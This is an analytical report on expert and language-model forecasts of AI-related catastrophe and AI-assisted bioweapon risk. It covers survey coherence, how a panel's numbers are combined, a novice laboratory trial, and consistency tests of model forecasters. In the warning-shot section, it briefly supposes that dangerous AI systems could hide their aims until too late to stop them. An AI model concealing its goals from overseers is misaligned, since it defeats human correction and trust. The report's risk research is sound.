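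Each expert's answers are coherent, but the medians aren't, because a 50% chance of the sign with those two conditional probabilities implies an overall risk of 0.8%. The median for P(S) is A's answer and the median for P(H given S) is B's, and nobody on the panel gave both. So whether a panel's medians break the 20% limit doesn't show whether any member made a mistake. The organisers have each person's answers, so they could run the test on those and report how many people failed it.

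Organisers who want a coherent set of numbers for the group can average the probabilities of the combined events. In the table, the probability that the sign and the harm both occur is 0.25% for A, 0.15% for B and 2.4% for C, which averages 0.93%. The average probability of the sign is 40%. Dividing 0.93% by 40% gives a group P(H given S) of 2.3%. The group's overall risk is 1.1%.

The plain average of the three conditional answers is lower, at 2.0%. Averaging the combined events gives more weight to C, who most expected the sign. This is reasonable because people who thought a sign likely gain some credibility when it appears. AI has since matched the virologists, so under this method the panel members who had called that improbable should now get less weight in the panel's answer.

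### The Delphi study and its definition of catastrophe

A much larger panel, of 272 experts, gave much higher probabilities. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

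Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and organisations added no new protections, they gave catastrophe an average probability of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective protections, these figures fell to about 12%, 12% and 11%, and no risk fell below 5%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these protections short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

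The chance that at least one of the 18 risks leads to catastrophe depends on how correlated they are. If each has a 10% chance, the combined chance is 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) when they are independent and 10% when they always occur together. Neither extreme is realistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next five years go badly, that each risk then independently has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that none does otherwise. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost exactly 20%.

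The panel's averages narrow the range a little, since the probability of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The experts did not estimate the joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of that correlation would come from overlap between the categories, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

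Whether 21% and 0.3% can be meaningfully compared depends on how similar the events are. The table also includes two forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026.

| Panel | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, whether or not AI helps | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists (medians) |
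| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |

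The difference in periods is the easiest to correct. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, which is three times the biorisk study's 1.5% and fifteen times its 0.3%. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is ten times as high as the biorisk study's, which should lower its probability. But the Delphi study also counts financial losses and harms such as a global collapse of democracy, which should raise it, and a $100 billion loss is much more common than an event that kills a million people. The researchers used a $10 billion financial threshold in a pilot, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year.

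Among the 2026 panel's forecasts, the one with a $100 billion threshold best shows how much the definition matters. The experts also said that if such an event occurred, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% median for the event gives a rough probability of about 16% by 2031, which is close to the Delphi study's numbers. The same panel gave at most a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030. Much of the gap between alarming and reassuring surveys therefore comes from what they count. The Delphi study's "10% chance of catastrophe" is not the probability of a million deaths alone, which can't be recovered from the published averages.

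The results also depend on who answered. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated the areas closest to their own work. They add that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for governing risk, which is a fair description of a 10% chance of mass death but less obviously true of a 10% chance of losing $100 billion.

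Combining the 0.08% and 1% in the table into a single forecast would require weighting them by the probabilities of slow and rapid progress, which the panel has not supplied. The institute's first report on the panel gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress, but this was the average expert's prediction of the share of panel members who would say that the world in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, critics noticed that the report presented this figure as a plain probability, and the institute corrected the wording.

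### Disagreement that survived debate

The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also tried to change each other's minds. In their median answers on AI, given below, "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

| By | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts |
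|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' forecast for extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. A superforecaster who accepted a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of eight would move from 0.38% to about 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

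They consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no outcome will embarrass them soon. Two findings fit the second explanation: the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

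A milder explanation is that many participants had heard the arguments before. Forecasters who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to change their forecasts when somebody repeats it. But this doesn't explain why participants gave so little weight to the disagreement itself. If dozens of capable forecasters have heard the same arguments and reached an answer eight times lower, that is some evidence that one's own answer is too high.

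The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts, chosen because they disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The worried and sceptical groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and again neither moved much. The researchers also looked for short-term questions whose answers should bring the groups closer together. Answering one of the best of these would be expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

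The same two groups were much closer on a broader question with a far longer horizon. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within a thousand years. Some of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore be about how soon things could go wrong. The broader definition must also explain part of the agreement, since it includes outcomes that people survive.

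Forecasters do sometimes converge. When Parry and colleagues resurveyed their panel on the risk of an outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers covered a notably narrower range than before. Between the two surveys, members had learned the results of a real laboratory trial and seen one another's forecasts. Tournament participants saw plenty of other people's opinions but no comparable result, which suggests that the trial contributed to the panel's convergence, although the study's design cannot separate its effect from that of seeing other forecasts.

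### Choosing which signs to watch

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to identify which future events would settle a disagreement if debate doesn't. A conditional tree is a diagram with the final outcome at the bottom, here human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and above it the events that would make that outcome more or less likely. Each branch shows the forecaster's probability of that outcome if the event happens and if it does not.

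The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then proposed events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers offered a $1,000 prize for supplying one of the most valuable questions. They turned the proposals into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their own forecast of extinction.

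From these answers the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects to change his or her mind on learning the answer. There are several formulas for it. A simple one is the expected size of the change:

P(S) × |P(H|S) − P(H)| + P(not S) × |P(H|not S) − P(H)|

In the virology test example, the sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and the overall risk is 0.3%. The risk rises to 1.5% if the sign appears and falls to 0.17% if it doesn't, so the expected change in the forecast is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.13, or about 0.24 percentage points. A sign that would raise the risk to 30% but has only a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing has an expected change of about 0.06 points, a quarter as much. Dramatic signs are often poor ones to watch for, because they almost never appear and their absence barely changes the forecast.

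McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sites because their users mostly choose questions that interest them, not questions that are informative about extinction.

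The researchers also expressed each question's value as a share of the forecaster's total uncertainty about extinction, and even the top question resolved only 6.3% of it. That question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. A question about revenue from deep learning resolved 1.7%, and the best of the popular questions resolved 0.3%. Low shares are normal for rare harms. In the virology example, learning the test result would remove only about 0.5% of the forecaster's uncertainty, measured by the Brier score, although a positive result would multiply the risk by five.

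The top question also shows a drawback of ranking signs this way. Large-scale deaths from AI are informative about extinction because they are a smaller case of the same thing, but a warning that comes after them is late. A less informative sign that arrives years earlier would be more useful to a government. Superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had managed to make AI systems follow human intentions.

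The evidence is also thin because eight people made most of the forecasts, often spending no more than a minute on each, and had to estimate very small probabilities decades away. The method measures only how far people expect to change their minds. Whether they actually change them that much will become clear only as the questions are settled, and the researchers plan to start checking in 2030.

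### Warnings that lower the estimate

One of the questions that most changed the experts' forecasts was about a "warning shot", an event that does limited damage and shows that worse is possible. An event would count if, by 2030, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, kept at least 5% of its adult citizens from voting in a national election, or restricted people's lives in some similar way. In the experts' averaged answers, extinction was more than twice as likely with such an event as without one.

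In the adversarial collaboration, the worried participants answered a similar question in the opposite direction. They would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe after warning shots, in this case escalating incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected governments and companies to take the danger seriously afterwards. Many of the same experts took part in both projects, so who was asked is not the obvious explanation. The researchers point out that only four to six experts answered each question about the trees. The experts may also have thought that a loss of rights and property would provoke a weaker response than deaths would, or would be harder to recover from.

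An expert can coherently raise or lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after a warning shot, because a warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous but also causes people to act. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and that dangerous AI ends in catastrophe 20% of the time if nobody responds. Warning shots occur in half of the dangerous futures and a tenth of the safe ones. The probability that AI is dangerous is then 56% after a warning shot and 12% without one. If nobody responds, the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a warning shot and 2.4% without. The response to a warning shot would have to cut the risk by more than 78% to bring it below the risk without one.

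So the disagreement depends on how strongly such incidents are tied to real danger and how well people would respond. If the most dangerous systems are good at hiding their aims until it is too late to stop them, incidents provide less evidence of danger, and a weaker response would be enough to lower the estimate. Anyone who would lower the estimate after a warning shot also has to raise it if the period passes without one.

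A question about the risk after an incident should therefore specify whether forecasters are to allow for the response.

### Median or mean

Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of some harm at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. Given the same estimates, a regulator who acts when the risk reaches 1% would act if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

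Nearly nine-tenths of that mean comes from one person's answer. The mean would be 4.3% if that person had said 20%, and 0.35% if they had declined the invitation. The median is much steadier, but only because it does not depend on how high the highest answers are. It would still be 0.3% if the two highest had been 40% and 50%.

For a decision based on expected deaths, the mean is better justified than the median. If each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right number, the overall probability is the average of their estimates, by the law of total probability. This assumes that 10% is a considered opinion, which the organisers can often check by asking. If it is more likely to be a misreading of the question, or an answer that people would give as a percentage but never as odds, the median is safer.

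Some analysts prefer the geometric mean, which for five answers is the fifth root of their product, here 0.31%. It treats an answer ten times too high and an answer ten times too low as equally serious, which suits estimates that differ by factors of ten. However, a single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some participants in the 2022 tournament answered zero.

The surveys differ partly because the biorisk study reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. When a few people give very high answers, as is usual for rare harms, the mean exceeds the median, so medians from the Delphi panel would probably look less alarming. Means do have an advantage in the Delphi study, because each expert gave a probability distribution over five levels of severity, and the mean of those distributions still adds up to 100%, while the medians for each level might not.

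Multiplying a group's average forecast by its average update can also give a different result from averaging its members' updated forecasts. To draw a tree for the whole group, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the experts' average probability of extinction, 17%, by the average factor by which each event raised it. Suppose one expert starts at 1% and would multiply that estimate by five after an event, while another starts at 33% and would not change it. Multiplying their average estimate, 17%, by their average factor, three, gives 51%. But after the event their estimates would be 5% and 33%, which average 19%. The researchers acknowledge that average updates can differ considerably from individual ones, and they calculated value of information for each person before averaging it.

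Published summaries often omit the data readers need to convert one kind of average into another, such as a median into a mean. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, half at 0.3% or less, and three-quarters at 1% or less. The mean could be as low as 0.33%, if everyone in the top quarter said 1%, or as high as 25%, if they all said 100%. The actual mean is surely much nearer the low end, but readers can't tell from the three published figures whether it is 0.5% or 3%.

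## Expert forecasts compared with what happened

Besides epidemics, forecasting panels have also answered questions about AI test scores, the price of hydrogen and a laboratory experiment, and many of these questions now have outcomes. Nobody can check a forecast of an epidemic in 2028 until that year is over.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The 169 specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of these had outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less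 accurate than the median participant.

On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters' were lower.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
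| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect rapid progress in language models, so multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, counts the same evidence several times. Treated as one observation, the results favour the specialists by perhaps 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities.

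Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general habit of expecting fast progress in one's own field.

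Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that did not happen. Like any forecast of zero, the no-change rule scores well when no improbable event happens, so its success is almost no evidence about how to forecast such events. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

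Participants' short-term accuracy did not show whose view of long-term risk to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is good evidence against a strong link but not against a modest one, because even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If half the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only 0.14.

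The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress also make little difference to estimates of extinction. Averaging the specialists' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 with the other group's 0.38% gives 1.7%. Giving the specialists 2.5 times as much weight raises this to about 2.3%, but that weighting assumes that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting extinction.

### A virology test that AI passed years early

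Most members of the 2025 biorisk panel, whose survey closed that February, thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. It also outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluator METR (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

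The forecasts were off by more than five years, and this became clear within about two months, so the error probably came partly from misjudging what AI systems could already do. TIME reports that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, was testing AI systems for this ability without the forecasters' knowledge. Organisers can reduce such errors by showing forecasters the latest test results before asking for predictions.

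The early result's implications for the risk of an epidemic are less clear. AI may be advancing faster than the panel thought. Other dangerous capabilities may then arrive early too, and the panel's estimate of a 1.5% chance of an epidemic in 2028, given a match on the test, could be too low. Alternatively, the test may have been easier for a language model than it looked, and a high score may go along with less practical ability than the panel assumed. In that case 1.5% is too high. Watching people use the models in a laboratory could help show which explanation is right, but more test scores would not help much.

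### What novices achieved in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received goals but no instructions for reaching them.

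The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that cannot replicate by itself. Together these represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

Parry and colleagues collected predictions of the trial's result from 77 forecasters who did not yet know it. The table gives the forecasters' median predictions and the success rates that the trial's planners had assumed when choosing how many people to recruit.

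| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. With so few people in each group, none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, but the order of the groups held in more than 75% of random resamplings of the answers.

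The trial was small but large enough to rule out some of these forecasts. If each of the 77 people with language models had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes would be less than one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.4%. The forecast error was smaller for the internet-only group, and that result is much less surprising, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

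The trial is much less informative about how many times more likely success is with AI. The estimated ratio of the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The overall medians of 27% and 12% imply a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside that interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because so few people succeeded. The trial therefore does not rule out that language models helped.

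There were some signs that language models helped. More people with language models succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55% of those without) and at producing the virus (18% against 12%), although slightly fewer succeeded at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core three. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, says the data give some confidence that there was no large effect.

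The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both success rates, but they look better on this measure because their medians of 40% and 30% imply a ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate. The virologists seem to have overestimated novices' general ability more than how much AI would help them.

Forecasters make similar mistakes about experiments outside biology. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) examined forecasts for 100 projects and found that people overestimate treatment effects on average, and that expertise in the field does not make them more accurate. Their average forecasts were still quite predictive of the actual effects. An organiser could therefore reasonably lower a panel's forecast of how much AI will help without discarding it.

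### From a test score to laboratory work

The panels underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with its help. They went wrong in inferring how much AI would help a beginner do the work from how well it answers questions. Someone who saw only one of these results could miss that error and conclude that experts are too complacent about AI (from the tests) or alarmist (from the trial).

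Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check.

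The forecasts suggest that panels may give test scores too much weight. Suppose that a virology score matters only because it predicts how much AI helps novices in the laboratory. The risk of an epidemic given the score is then a weighted average of the risks given each possible laboratory result. The panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A weighted average of these three numbers cannot exceed 1.3%, but the earlier panel put the risk at 1.5% given the test score alone. If a high score meant a 20% chance of the 25% result and an 80% chance of the 5% result, the risk would be 0.38%.

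The comparison is between different people. AI that troubleshoots experiments might help a trained biologist more than a novice, and a high score may also be a sign of progress in other dangerous areas. A panel could ask its members how much of the increase they forecast comes from help to novices, help to trained biologists, and progress in other areas. Members who attribute most of it to novices should reconsider a fivefold increase.

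The trial may also understate the danger. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, notes that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that 40% never uploaded an image for advice. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results don't set an upper limit on what later models can do. On the other hand, participants did not face the real obstacles of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and they practised the steps separately rather than combining them into one project.

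In 2022 the superforecasters expected less progress on AI tests than the specialists did and were less accurate. In the trial they again gave the lowest forecasts, but this time they were the most accurate. A tendency to expect little change would explain both results, so neither is a good reason to prefer superforecasters, or specialists, on every question about AI.

### Do forecasters update as they said they would?

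A conditional forecast is useful for planning only if it matches what the forecaster will believe when the condition is met. The trial partly tests this, because Parry and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after they learned the result. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again three months later. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

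The direction of the changes makes sense for a panel that had expected more novices to succeed. If changes up and down had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the forecasters had also seen one another's answers and may have influenced each other.

The most accurate forecasters were as likely as the others to lower their estimates after the trial. Six of the 15 most accurate did so, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. This is puzzling because people who had predicted the trial accurately learned less from it and should have had less reason to change their minds. However, the numbers are small, and even the best forecasters may have been somewhat surprised.

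The closest the forecasters came to a stated commitment was a median forecast of 0.3% if a trial with 2026 models found that 5% of novices succeeded. After a real trial with 2025 models found 5.2%, the median was 0.2%. If anything, the real result should have been less reassuring about 2028 than the hypothetical one, because it came from older models. But a gap of 0.1 percentage points between two medians may depend on a handful of people, so it is not much evidence either way.

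The virology test raises a more serious doubt, because AI met the condition for the first panel's 1.5% forecast almost a year early, yet the second panel's median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The second panel answered before any of its members knew how Active Site's trial had turned out, but at least several months after o3's result, since Active Site first approached the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial in August 2025.

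There are innocent explanations, though some work better than others.

The gap could exist because the two panels had different members. The second panel had its own mix of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, who had not committed to 1.5%. But three-quarters of them gave 1% or less, so a few unusual members can't explain the gap. For this explanation to hold, the second panel would have to come from a generally less worried population.

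The second panel's question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, whatever the death toll. This broader definition should raise the estimate, so it makes the gap harder to explain.

**Other evidence.** By the second survey, AI companies had strengthened their safeguards, which the first panel had expected to reduce the risk. Forecasters may also have seen that AI could pass the test without much else changing in the world. But the other evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.2 to bring an estimate of 1.5% back to 0.3%. The trial result surprised most forecasters but moved their median only from 0.3% to 0.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Four independent pieces of evidence that strong would be needed to cancel the virology result.

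Conditional questions may also lead forecasters to exaggerate the effect of the condition. A forecaster who has just read about AI matching top virologists is thinking about that one fact, and may feel that the answer should be clearly higher than the previous one. Months later, the same fact is one news item among many. Some members of the second panel may not have known about o3's score, or may have started from the first panel's published 0.3%. The two surveys aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

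A proper test of whether forecasters update as they said they would has to survey the same people again. TIME reported that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to do this with the first panel. The organisers would have to link each person's old and new answers, because the two medians can match even if nobody kept to their earlier forecast. They should keep the event and the year the same, and ask each person whether they accept that AI has met the condition. It would also be sensible to collect the new estimate before reminding people of the old one, since otherwise some will repeat 1.5% to appear consistent.

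The organisers would still have to separate a failure to update from a response to other news. Suppose an expert originally forecast a risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with the virology result, and now forecasts 0.6% after that result. This looks like less than half of the predicted change. To check whether other news explains the gap, the organisers could ask again about one of the first survey's thirteen scenarios, since AI has probably not reached all of them. They would need one that AI has not reached and that is demanding enough to imply the virology result as well. If the expert's forecast of the risk under that scenario has also fallen from 1.5% to 0.6%, other evidence has reduced the risk by a factor of 2.5. Applying the same reduction to the 1.5% originally forecast for the virology result gives 0.6%, so the expert has kept to the original forecast. If the forecast under the other scenario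 is still 1.5%, the expert has not.

The second panel committed to a forecast of 0.7% if language models raise novices' success rate fivefold to 25%, and a repeat of the trial could test that commitment. METR's post recommends running such trials about twice a year and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million. However, the panel does not expect the success rate to reach 25% soon. Its median forecast for the group with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

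## Tests of language models as forecasters of rare events

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions in a day, while a panel of 77 people soon tires of answering. They can therefore ask the model about the same event in dozens of ways and compare its answers, which makes contradictions much easier to find in a model's forecasts than in an expert's.

### How a model arrives at a number

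A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. Forecasting tests usually ask the model for a number, which it writes like any other text, but researchers can also get a forecast from the probabilities it gives to particular tokens.

A language model works out each probability from the wording of the question, without consulting a stored table of consistent probabilities. If a researcher asks for P(H) in one session and P(H|S) in another, the model gives the second answer without access to the first. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says that contradictions between related forecasts are therefore the norm, since nothing in the usual procedure enforces even simple rules of probability.

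### Three questions and one rule

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this weakness into a test that needs no outcomes. For conditional forecasts, the test asks a model three separate questions and checks whether

P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a language model assigns a 10% chance to a warning sign, and a 1.5% chance to the harm if the sign appears. To be consistent, it must assign a 0.15% chance to both happening. If it assigns 0.5% instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

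Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks of this kind, including one for an event and its opposite and one for the law of total probability. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles and used a language model to combine them into linked sets. Small discrepancies are unavoidable, so they counted as failures only contradictions at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the conditional check on 41% of the sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from news articles. It failed the total probability check nearly half the time. Models have improved much since 2024, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

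Violations of the conditional check also gave some indication of a model's accuracy. Across the models tested, they correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for news questions. Errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, correlated less closely with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues accept that better models are simply both more accurate and more consistent. The check on total probability was much less informative, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. One reason may be that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes it but fails the conditional check, which would require the probability of both events happening to be half of 50%, or 25%.

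Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts from a small model, GPT-4o mini, to reduce contradictions between them. The forecasts then did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy against real outcomes.

The test's threshold for failure is also too lenient for rare harms. Suppose a model assigns a harm a probability of 0.1% and, in another session, assigns its absence a probability of 99%. The second answer implies a risk of 1%, ten times the first. Under the paper's formula, the violation is about 0.005, half the threshold for failure. A version of the test for rare harms should also check the ratio between the two risk estimates.

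### Betting against the model

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test a set of answers for coherence all at once. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and it exists only if the probabilities used as prices are incoherent. They calculate the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. They asked 15 models about a stock's return the next day, given its returns over the previous 60 days, and asked each question in a separate session.

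In one example, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 81.67% to the return landing in either range, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If bets are priced at these probabilities and each pays a third of a dollar, a trader can buy a bet on each of the two ranges for a total of 26.1 cents and sell a bet on the combined range for 27.2 cents. If the return lands in either range, the winning bet covers what the trader owes on the combined bet. If it lands elsewhere, nobody owes anything. The trader keeps 1.1 cents in both cases.

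The guaranteed profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. In the example, raising the two smaller probabilities by 1.1 percentage points each and lowering the largest by 1.1 points would remove the contradiction, and no smaller adjustment would.

The average profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). The most coherent model was not the most advanced, since the 15 models included newer and more powerful ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

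An adjustment of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters to a forecast of 40%, but it is two-thirds of a forecast of 0.3%. Contradictions may shrink as the probabilities do, but the stock questions cannot show whether this happens because they mostly concerned events with probabilities well above 1%.

The contradictions were worse when questions linked several events. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks moving together, the guaranteed profit rose by an average of 0.24 cents per dollar. Adding questions can only reveal more contradictions, so they also compared sets of equal size. The more closely linked sets were still less coherent, by 0.1 cents for two stocks and 0.2 cents for two days. This suggests that conditional risk forecasts may be especially prone to contradictions, because they consist entirely of linked questions.

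Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. The worst were two notes from the user, one saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and the other expressing optimism. Even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the answers significantly less coherent, as did a real news headline about the company. Adding a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. An analyst who pastes an alarming news story above a question about epidemics may therefore get worse estimates than one who supplies the base rate.

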